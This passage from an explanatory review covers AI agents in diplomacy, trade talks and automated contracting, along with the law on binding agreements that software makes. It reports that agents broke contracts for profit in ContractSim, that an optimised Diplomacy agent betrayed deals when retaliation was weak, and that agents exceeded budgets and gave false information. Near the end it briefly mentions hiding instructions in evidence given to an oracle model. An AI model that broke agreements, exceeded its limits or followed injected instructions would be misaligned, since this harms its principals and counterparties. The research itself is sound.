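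People still did the most delicate drafting. One of the Israeli group's red lines was any justification of the October 7 attack, and some people worried that this would prevent anyone from explaining why it had happened. Between rounds, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, so people could still describe its causes without crossing the line.

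Konya and colleagues call this a case study and not research. There was no comparison group, so the models' contribution is unknown. The participants were all committed to peacebuilding, and none was negotiating for a government. The project shows that a model can put shared demands into words during a war if people from each side control the questions and approve the text.

### Benchmarks built on UN records and foreign policy

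Adopting a text is harder to simulate than writing one. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNBench, a benchmark built on the UN Security Council's drafts, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024. One or more countries, known as penholders, write a draft resolution and revise it in private consultations. To pass, it needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

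In the first task, a model plays a draft's author and picks the country that co-sponsored it. GPT-4o, the best model tested, was right 73 percent of the time when choosing between two countries and 46 percent with five. In other tasks, the model votes as a given country or predicts whether a draft will pass. Because 1,880 of the 1,978 drafts passed, a program that always predicted success would be right 95 percent of the time. The researchers therefore scored these tasks by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each possible outcome. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on votes and 0.68 on adoption.

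Those two results may be swapped. A program that always gives the most common answer scores 0.33 when there are three possible votes and 0.50 when a draft either passes or fails. DeBERTa, an older text classifier, has these scores in the paper, but with 0.50 for votes and 0.33 for adoption. Either way, the data contain only 16 votes against, too few to show much about how well a model predicts a veto.

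The last task was to write a country's speech after the vote. The models' speeches usually captured the meaning of the real ones but shared few exact phrases with them. Exact wording matters little in a speech, which can make the same point in many ways, but a resolution often depends on it. UNBench does not ask a model to write or amend a resolution, so it tests knowledge of the Council's politics more than drafting.

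The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI tested the advice models give. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries in these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. The questions have no correct answers, and the benchmark records only which course a model tends to recommend.

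Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models treated countries differently, often recommending milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. A British ministry could therefore get more forceful advice than a Chinese one in the same situation. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different biases, but a ministry can repeat the test by swapping the country names in its own questions.

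### Simulated trade talks

Unlike those two benchmarks, *TradeWar* simulates what happens after an agreement is adopted, an approach it calls "execution-grounded". Six invented countries negotiate once a year for five years over tariffs and how much of each product to buy from whom. A program turns a signed deal into precise terms, rejects impossible ones, and works out what each exporter can deliver. It then updates a score that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

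A deal can deliver less than expected even when both sides keep it. If an exporter can produce 100 units but has promised 80 to one country and 60 to another, with equal priority, the countries receive about 57 and 43 units. Deals also affect outsiders. When a country promises one supplier 30 percent of its purchases, the other suppliers are left with 70 percent, and their shares shrink in proportion.

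| Agent | Proposals accepted (%) | Economic score | Trade targets met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15 | 38.4 | 9.2 |
| Fixed rules | 35 | 46.9 | 28.4 |
| Model with instructions only | 75 | 57.1 | 43.6 |
| Model with memory of the talks | 80 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| TACTIC | 85 | 68.8 | 71.3 |

TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, records what earlier deals delivered and which partners proved reliable. The paper concludes that the agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's value. Its table supports this only in part, since the five agents rank in the same order on every measure, but the agreement rate understates some of the differences between them. TACTIC had only slightly more proposals accepted than the model with memory, yet it met far more of its targets.

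Over 20 successive simulations, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that discarded its lessons after each simulation reached 65.2. This is probably the most useful finding for a trade ministry, which could keep a similar record of lessons. The ranking of the agents is less useful because the researchers designed TACTIC and the simulation together, and every model-based agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which lost to a one-line rule in TERMS-Bench.

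### Why diplomacy resists evaluation

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched 79,954 publications on AI and its governance, from 2018 to April 2026, for direct evaluations of AI for foreign policy. They screened mainly titles and abstracts and found 12. Seven used stand-ins such as the games Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five covered topics such as wargames and territorial disputes, and none of their titles mentions drafting or treaties. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out both UNBench and the CSIS benchmark, which the paper cites elsewhere, but even ten times as many would be only 0.15 percent of the total.

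They give three main reasons why the subject is hard to test. A real negotiation has no fixed set of moves, and the parties can change the institutions that make the rules. The facts a test would need are often hidden, because states conceal and misrepresent what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different offer. People also disagree about what counts as success, because a government may want security, economic gain and re-election from the same treaty, and deciding how to weigh them is political.

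Secrecy makes it harder to test how well models draft these texts. States are least willing to release the records that would make the best test, and companies have commercial reasons not to publish their failures. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have run good tests in secret.

They propose testing models on small tasks rather than on diplomacy as a whole. One such task is reviewing draft language, where examiners could check whether a model cites the text accurately, keeps track of obligations, handles ambiguity properly and refers questions to a person when it should. A ministry could run this test on old drafts whose history it knows, for example by giving a model an early version of a treaty and checking whether it flags the phrases that later caused disputes. The test would need disputes that the model had not read about in training.

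### What governments and the UN are known to do

The United Nations has the longest public record in this area. Konya and colleagues report that it has held more than 60 online dialogues since 2020, in places including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The dialogues collect and compare the views of many people at once. The UN envoy Stephanie Williams used them to support the formal talks during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. They began before general language models were available, and they are evidence of computer-assisted consultation, not of models writing agreements.

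Public evidence about foreign ministries is thinner. Jensen and colleagues report that the US State Department has set up a hub to encourage its staff to experiment with AI in diplomatic work, but this doesn't show whether anyone has used a model on a treaty text. Pozniak and Sania write that AI has already entered foreign-policy work and that many early uses appear administrative.

Most of the more ambitious uses are researchers' proposals. Liang and colleagues suggest that diplomats could use language models to forecast whether a draft will pass, and lobby earlier if it looks likely to fail. Tessler and colleagues mention conflict resolution as a possible use of the Habermas Machine. Neither study tested its proposal with diplomats negotiating for a state.

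#### Secrets and suppliers

A delegation's instructions are more sensitive than most companies' playbooks. A ministry that puts them into a foreign company's model has to trust the company, and perhaps its government. Removing names from a draft offers little protection, because the content usually identifies the negotiation. It is safer to use outside models only for published texts and keep fallback positions on the ministry's own computers.

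Governments become more dependent on a language model the more they use it. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared data systems can make it hard for a government to change suppliers. They also warn that ministries and allies using the same model may share its mistakes, just as two parties to a contract can when both use the same model.

#### Countries and languages with fewer records

A model learns most about the states that have produced the most text. The Security Council's five permanent members vote on almost everything, while most countries in UNBench took part in fewer than 250 votes. A model asked to predict a small island state's position has much less evidence to use, and may instead give the position of a larger neighbour. A foreign ministry that relied on the prediction might not notice the mistake, although the state's own diplomats would.

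The language of a model's instructions and examples can also affect how well it drafts. Before the peacebuilders' dialogues, Konya and colleagues tried different mixtures of English, Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic in both. Native speakers compared the resulting statements without knowing how the model had produced them, and in every case they preferred those from instructions and examples in their own language. An English tool with a translation step may therefore serve a delegation that works in Arabic less well, and the delegation can run the same blind comparison before the talks begin.

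## When an agreement made by software binds its principal

A company's software buying agent can close a deal that nobody at the company has read. Contract law can still hold the company to the deal, because courts mostly judge agreement by how a party's words and conduct would look to a reasonable outsider, not by what the party was thinking. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal cited two English examples. In one, the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. In the other, insurers let a program issue policies within limits they had set, and each policy bound them even before they knew it existed.

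It is harder to decide who is responsible when software accepts an offer, and what happens when the software agrees to something its user never wanted.

### Rules for automated contracts

The main American rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a standard text that states can enact. It dates from 1999, when a typical automated contract was an order from one company's computer to another's. Under section 14, which Massachusetts enacted in the usual wording (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A party therefore can't escape the contract by arguing that no human intended it. The drafters found the necessary intention in the programming and use of the machine.

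The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law expressly covers systems whose output is not fully predictable.

| Question | UETA | UNCITRAL Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| Is a contract valid if no person reviewed it? | Yes (section 14) | Yes (Article 5) |
| Whose act is the software's acceptance? | The act of the person using it as a tool (section 9) | Whatever the parties agreed, or else the act of the person using the system for that purpose (Article 7) |
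| What if the output was unexpected? | Mostly left to the ordinary law of mistake | Still the user's act, but the other party sometimes can't rely on it (optional Article 8) |

UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. This rule protects a person who types 100 instead of 10, but not a company whose own software makes the error.

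Article 8 of the Model Law is more useful to such a company. The other party can't rely on the software's action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

It can be unclear who the user is when a third party runs the software. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

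The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, including in New York. The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL's status table (2026) lists enactments of its other model laws but has no column for this one, which suggests that no country had reported enacting it by September 2026. In 2025, the Commonwealth produced a model law on digital trade, which is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

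### Actual and apparent authority

When a person negotiates for a principal, agency law determines whether the deal binds the principal. Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, expressly or by implication. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead the other party to believe that the agent has authority, and the other party reasonably relies on that belief. If a furniture shop appoints a sales manager but privately forbids her to give discounts above 10 percent, a customer who is given 15 percent can usually hold the shop to that discount.

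These rules are hard to apply to software. A legal agent must agree to act under the principal's control, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software does not give this agreement. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law.

The more practical difficulty is that software owes no duties and has no money. If the sales manager exceeds her authority and the deal binds the shop, the shop can claim its loss from her. If the deal doesn't bind the shop, the customer can usually claim from her, because she presented herself as having authority. Neither claim is possible against software, so the shop or the customer bears the loss unless they can recover it from the software's supplier.

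Courts could still apply apparent authority to software by analogy, because the doctrine depends on the principal's conduct and the other party's beliefs, neither of which requires the agent to be a person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the outcome of a dispute with a third party depends on what the third party knows about the relationship between principal and agent.

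### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

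In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

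Moffatt v. Air Canada gives only limited support for enforcing deals that software negotiates. Moffatt won because Air Canada had carelessly given false information through its chatbot, so Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also gave no evidence of what kind of chatbot it was, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. But the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI system can't escape liability for harm by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

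### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore on which the company B2C2 traded automatically. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which had supplied most of the orders on its exchange, so the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then treated two traders' loans as at risk and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

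Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. No person on either side knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

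The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, along with anything he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and intending to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he set it mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority also held that the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

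#### Why language models are harder

The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. Someone had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin, so the court could ask why they chose it. Nobody chooses a language model's words this way. When an agent writes "We accept $650", the words depend on its training, its instructions and everything the other side has written, often with some randomness added. The developer does not know about the purchase, and the principal has not seen the conversation.

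Suppose a buyer's agent mistakenly offers $6,500 instead of $650, and the seller's agent accepts immediately. The error may be obvious from the messages, but no person has read them. A court looking for a person who knew of the mistake might find none, and the seller would then keep the extra money.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had raised a similar objection to the trial judgment in Quoine. They argued that a party who trades by algorithm never knows of a mistake when the contract is made, so the rule on mistake would never apply to such a party. The majority answered that the rule can apply if the programmer foresaw a type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it. This answer is reasonable for a fixed price, but a language model could exploit a mistake that nobody foresaw or designed it to exploit.

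A court could treat the seller as knowing whatever its agent received, as agency law usually does with a human agent's knowledge. Or, as Article 8 allows, it could ask what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have understood from the messages. The second approach seems better, since the court wouldn't have to decide whether a model knows anything. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on a party's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

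### A $500 limit and a $650 purchase

Suppose a café owner tells her agent to buy a used coffee grinder for no more than $500. The agent agrees to pay a dealer $650, much as weaker models sometimes exceeded their budgets in tests. Similar grinders sell for about $600. Whether the agreement binds the owner depends mainly on what the dealer knew.

| What the dealer knew | Agency law by analogy | Model Law with Article 8 |
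|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | Probably binds the café | Binds the café |
| The owner had set a $500 limit | Does not bind the café | Does not bind the café if it could not reasonably have expected the purchase |

The agent had no actual authority to pay $650, but the owner had sent it into the market with the power to accept offers. A dealer would have no reason to suspect a problem at $650 for a $600 grinder, but should at $6,500. If the dealer didn't know about the limit, the deal would therefore probably bind the café in the United States, where section 14 removes the objection that nobody reviewed it. The café would be $150 over budget, but only about $50 over the market price.

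If the dealer knew that the owner had set a limit of $500, it could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to pay $650. The café could refuse the deal, unless the owner later approved it or kept the grinder knowing what had happened. Article 8 might protect her less than agency law does. If she knew that her agent sometimes exceeded its budget, a court might find that she could reasonably have expected the purchase. Article 8 would then not release her, even if the dealer knew the limit. She would have to rely on agency law or the ordinary law of mistake, both of which the Model Law leaves in place.

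The dealer's knowledge would be less clear if the agent itself had written "We can't go above $500". Agents often reveal their principals' limits, as Liu's tests showed, but buyers also say this when bluffing. A dealer who then received an acceptance at $650 could reasonably think the café had raised its offer. A statement from the owner herself would be much better evidence of a real limit.

The agent's actual authority also depends on how the mandate is worded. If the owner had written only "buy a good grinder at a fair price", the agent might have had actual authority to pay $650. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion is bound by its reasonable choices, including ones she regrets.

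### Who should bear the loss

UNCITRAL's starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. This protects the dealer, who can't see the café's private instructions, and gives the café a reason to install a program that blocks purchases above $500, like the one Liu tested.

The rule is harsher on consumers, who can do little to test an agent before they rely on it. In 2025, the European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, adopted separate rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for businesses (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute had not approved them as of May.

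Making the developer pay has some appeal because the developer can fix a fault for every customer at once. It makes most sense when the developer said the software would enforce a spending limit and it didn't. But a developer can't know whether the owner typed the wrong limit or what a used grinder is worth to her. If it had to pay for every bad bargain, it might stop letting its agents close deals. The Model Law does not affect a user's claims against a software provider, although the provider's terms may limit what the user can recover.

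A platform could prevent many of these disputes by checking authority before a deal closes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority, so that a seller can confirm what an agent is authorized to do instead of relying on appearances. A marketplace could show both sides the $500 limit and reject any acceptance above it.

The drawback of showing dealers the agent's limit is that one who would have taken $420 could ask for $500. The platform could instead keep the limit private and check it only when the agent tries to accept a deal. The dealer needs to know only whether the deal is authorised, and this check would tell it that.

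The platform would also need clear rules for reversing errors. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. In a separate notice on its website, Quoine claimed a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that it had no such right under the contract.

For most purchases, the fairest rule is probably that the principal honours the deal if the seller had no reason to know of the limit, then recovers the loss from whoever promised to enforce the limit. If a platform promised to block purchases above $500 but let the $650 purchase through, the platform should pay, because both the café and the dealer relied on its check.

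## Checking and enforcing what was agreed

A binding contract gives the café owner a legal right to her coffee grinder, but the dealer still has to send it. If it never arrives, suing over $650 would probably cost more than the grinder is worth. For most agreements, the parties need checks they can make without a court. They have four questions to answer, and a good answer to one doesn't make a good answer to the others more likely.

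| Question | A way to check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did both sides record the same terms? | Each agent submits the terms, and a program compares them | Both agents submit the same words but mean different things |
| Does the text mean what they intended? | Translate clauses into code and run test cases | The code replaces a vague term with a poor substitute |
| Can each side perform? | Estimate the chance of keeping every promise | The figures come from the party making the promise |
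| Did each side perform? | Compare payments, deliveries or measurements with the contract | The records are missing, wrong or forged |

### Recording the same terms

In a free conversation, it can be unclear whether anyone has accepted an offer. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, pairs of agents divided two goods while a program looked for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. One agent stated the agreed division but never used the word. Another put it on the same line as the terms, so the program didn't count it. A third made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message.

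Structured acceptance removes most of this ambiguity. Each offer is a form with a field for each issue, and an acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. PieArena uses a stricter version, in which both agents fill in the final terms separately and there is no deal unless the two forms match.

The study designed such forms for A2A, a standard that Google announced in April 2025 for agents that delegate tasks to each other and negotiate. Its companion, Anthropic's MCP, connects an agent to tools and data. Both standards govern how messages travel but don't check whether a deal makes sense. The study therefore added a program that inspects each message before delivery and returns any that break the rules, such as an offer made after the deadline.

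The first agent valued good A twice as much as good B, and the second had the opposite preference. The best deal gave each agent all of its preferred good, while splitting both goods evenly achieved only 75 percent of the best total value. Each row covers 30 negotiations, but the last two columns include only those that ended in a deal.

| Model | Setup | Deals (%) | Average share of best total (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
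|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0 | 75.3 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forms | 100 | 75.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forms and checks | 100 | 78.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3 | 76.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Forms | 100 | 83.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Forms and checks | 100 | 82.8 | 5.8 |

The gain in deals is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the smaller model's three conversations that had been counted as failures and found that two had ended in real agreements, so its true rate of agreement was about 97 percent. The checks made results more predictable but didn't lead the agents to the best trade.

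The same two models also bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 auctions and Llama 3.1 8B in only one, although the item always went to the right bidder. A company that changes the model behind its agent should therefore test the agent again, even if the rules and forms stay the same.

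Exact matching may be much harder with more parties. Three agents had to agree on one division of five tasks within six rounds, but they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The researchers suspect that using a small model contributed to the failures.

### Turning clauses into code

Two forms that both contain "delivery: 30 days" match even if the seller counts from the deposit and the bakery from the signature. Translating the clause into formal logic or code can expose the difference, because code needs a definite starting date. The duty in the oven contract becomes

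deposit on day t → oven working at the Premises by day t + 30,

and the late fee becomes

price = 20,000 − min(100 × d, 2,000),

where d is the number of full days of delay. The parties can then try some cases. An oven that is five days late costs $19,500, and one that is 30 days late costs $18,000. If the bakery expected a larger reduction for a month's delay, it can object before signing.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole contracts. It treats a contract as a test C on everything that happens while the contract runs, with C = 1 if the parties met all their obligations and C = 0 otherwise. The test can take earlier events into account, so it can handle a term such as "if the port closes, the Deadline moves". It can also reveal gaps where the contract leaves several courses of action open or demands something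 impossible in some situation.

Other terms are hard to translate into code. Suppose the seller promises "reasonable efforts" to deliver before a holiday. What counts as reasonable depends on the cost, what other sellers would do, and events that nobody listed. A programmer could replace the phrase with a checklist, such as calling three trucking companies, but a seller could complete it without really trying, or try hard in some other way and fail it. The oven contract has the same problem with events the seller "could not reasonably have prevented". Parties often choose such words because they can't foresee every case, so it is usually better for the code to calculate dates and sums and for a named person to decide what is reasonable.

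A language model could also be the judge. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two agents cross a small board on which entering each square uses up a coloured chip. The agents could promise to supply chips for each other's moves. In one version, a judge model turned their conversation into a list of squares and who would supply the chip for each, both agents had to accept the list, and a program then carried it out. In another, the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether a promise covered that move. The researchers found the judge highly accurate, but deciding who promised a chip for a square is much easier than deciding whether a seller made reasonable efforts.

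### Being able to perform

A party can sincerely promise something it can't deliver, as the exporters in *TradeWar* did when they sold more than they could produce. Sajja and colleagues assess this risk by the probability that the parties will satisfy the contract's test C if they follow a given plan. A contract passes if some plan makes this probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk of failure.

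Suppose a caterer promises four weekly deliveries, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing. The chance that all four arrive is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. If the contract lets the caterer make up one missed delivery the following week, and the replacement always arrives, the caterer's chance of fulfilling the contract rises to about 99 percent.

Language models often leave such clauses out. In the ContractSim simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The models reached workable contracts when there was little uncertainty. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models also failed to add useful terms for contingencies unless instructed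 to. A principal could at least tell her agent to ask what happens if a delivery fails.

The calculation needs accurate inputs, but in ContractSim, as in most real sales, only the supplier knows its spoilage and delivery losses. A customer could ask for past delivery records, or for a deposit that the supplier loses if it fails to deliver.

### Finding out whether they performed

Sajja and colleagues report that models in ContractSim broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes to earn extra profit, even when the contract was easy to keep. Instructions or incentives to comply cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned significantly less. An agent that bargained honestly may therefore still need supervision when it has to pay or deliver.

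Companies have begun to use software to monitor signed contracts. PYMNTS's *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026) describes a tool that reads supplier agreements and flags discounts, credits and renewals that a company might miss. Docusign is also buying Suplari, which analyses companies' spending, and plans to flag purchases that fall outside contract terms, as Bishop reports in *A rare second exit* (2026). Combining contract and spending data makes sense because the contract contains the agreed price, but only the payment records show what the company paid. With both, a program can easily find an invoice for 1,200 units at full price when the contract gives 5 percent off orders above 1,000.

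Vendors' figures for the savings from such tools may be too high, because the company may not yet have received a refund for a flagged discount, and its staff might have found some of the errors anyway. Payment records also can't show whether an oven works.

#### Treaties

Remote data can settle some questions about a treaty but not others. The network that monitors nuclear testing detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Its seismometers can locate an explosion and estimate its size, but proving that the explosion was nuclear usually requires traces of radioactive gas, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

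The river treaty discussed earlier, which limits mercury discharges, would be harder to monitor. Satellite images can show that a factory is running, but not how much mercury is in its waste water. Samples taken at the border can show how much mercury crosses it, but not which factory released it. Inspectors would have to take samples at the factory, so the treaty would have to give them access.

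Models can help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 factories are cheating, and that a model flags 90 percent of the cheating factories but also 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag nine cheating factories and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of the flagged factories would be cheating. These flags would be very useful for choosing which factories to inspect, but they wouldn't be grounds for accusing a government. A language model could also compare a state's reports with each other and with trade data, though a consistent report can still be false. Collecting more data also can't settle what the parties meant by an ambiguous word.

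### When a promise holds without trust

Checking matters partly because it changes what a party gains by cheating. Let G be the gain from breaking a promise, p the chance that someone detects it, and L the loss that follows detection. Breaking the promise is worth G − pL on average, compared with 0 for keeping it. A party that cares only about its own results will therefore keep the promise if

G ≤ p × L.

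With a gain G of 10 and a loss L of 40, the probability of detection p must be at least 25 percent. If detection also takes away the gain, the condition becomes (1 − p)G ≤ pL, and 20 percent is enough.

False accusations weaken the incentive. If an honest party faces the same loss with probability f, breaking the promise raises its chance of punishment only from f to p, so the condition becomes

G ≤ (p − f) × L.

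If 30 percent of cheating is detected and 10 percent of honest conduct is wrongly punished, cheating adds only 8 to the expected loss, so a gain of 10 makes it worthwhile. Such errors are a serious problem for promises in ordinary language. The program that searched Cicero's games for broken commitments was wrong about nearly half of those it flagged.

The penalty for breaking an agreement must also fall on someone who cares about it. A shop that cheats may lose its customers, but Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. Penalties will usually have to reach the agent's principal, through a deposit or a record tied to the principal's identity.

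### Diplomacy agents that punish broken deals

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested punishment in Diplomacy. They started with agents that could play but not communicate, and let them make formal deals about the next turn. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other. In the other, each could propose an exact set of moves for both. A deal existed only if both players chose it.

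To choose a deal, an agent simulated what might happen next under many possible deals. It looked for the one with the highest value of

s₁ × s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two players' surpluses over having no deal. Game theorists call this the Nash bargaining solution. It favours balanced deals, because the product is small if either side gains little.

When the software made deals binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. The researchers then let agents break their deals. The more sophisticated deal-breakers assumed that their partners would keep the deal and chose their best move in response. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

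Two kinds of agent defended themselves against players that broke deals. One refused all further deals with such a player. The other, which Kramár and colleagues call a sanctioning agent, tried as hard to lower the deal-breaker's chance of winning as to raise its own. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, the deal-breakers won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

Finally, the researchers optimised a deal-breaker to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its deals until the immediate gain from breaking one was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. In the non-aggression version, in games where it broke a deal, it did so at turn 82 of 101 on average. Overall, it honoured 99.7 to 99.8 percent of its deals and won only 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than the sanctioning agents.

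This fits the inequality. Every player sees every move, so detection is certain, and a deal holds as long as the loss from retaliation exceeds the gain from breaking it. Towards the end of the game, players have less left to lose. The same is true of a supplier near the end of its last contract with a customer, so the customer has good reason to hold back part of the payment until the end.

An agent also hurts its own chances when it punishes another. Kramár and colleagues found that agents might therefore gradually stop punishing if they could keep learning. Their agents exchanged exact lists of permitted moves, so it was always clear when one had broken an agreement. Language models that promise "support in the north" would first have to agree on what counts as breaking the promise.

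### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can set the penalty in advance, so that enforcement doesn't rely on other players retaliating. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) shows how this works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's reward before and after both sign a contract requiring a defector to pay the other player 1.5.

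| This player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 → −1 | −3 → −1.5 |
| Defect | 0 → −1.5 | −2 → −2 |

Without the contract, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get −2. With it, cooperating is always better and both get −1, so each player is willing to sign. The inequality holds because defecting gains a player 1, detection is certain and the loss is 1.5.

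Christoffersen and colleagues proved much more generally that self-interested agents will end up with the largest possible total reward if contracts can be detailed enough and all actions are visible. They also trained agents on harder games. In one, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and one agent can offer to pay another to clean it. Agents with contracts earned more in total than separately trained agents in nearly every test.

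In the theorem, one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps the whole gain, while the others do no better than they would without a contract. If several agents can make proposals, the theorem no longer guarantees the best total payoff. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand for each game.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar contracts on six language models in four games of this kind. All the models defected when they played once with no mechanism to support cooperation. The two most effective mechanisms were contracts with payments and a mediator that could act for any player who delegated its choice. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing, as they would in a large online market.

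A language model in a real market has no reward that a contract can reduce automatically, so its principal has to make the payment. If the principal could refuse to pay, the contract would need its own enforcement.

### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow solves this by collecting the money first. The bakery could give $20,000 to a neutral third party, who pays the seller once the oven works. The seller then gains nothing by keeping the oven, and the bakery can't take the oven and refuse to pay. But if the two disagree about whether the oven works, the escrow agent must investigate or wait for someone else to decide, and neither side can use the money in the meantime.

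A smart contract gives the escrow agent's job to a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The program holds digital money and releases it when a coded condition is met. This works well when the condition concerns the ledger itself, such as the arrival of another payment. If the condition concerns something physical, such as an oven, the program needs an outside source of facts, called an oracle, and whoever controls the oracle in effect controls the money.

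The program also executes any mistakes in its code. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to withdraw about 3.6 million ether. A language model that translates an agreement into code could introduce a similar flaw. If a model serves as the oracle, it has to read evidence from the parties, and one of them could hide instructions in that evidence. It is probably safest to start with small payments for digital goods, since a program can check delivery itself.

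### Agents that read each other's code

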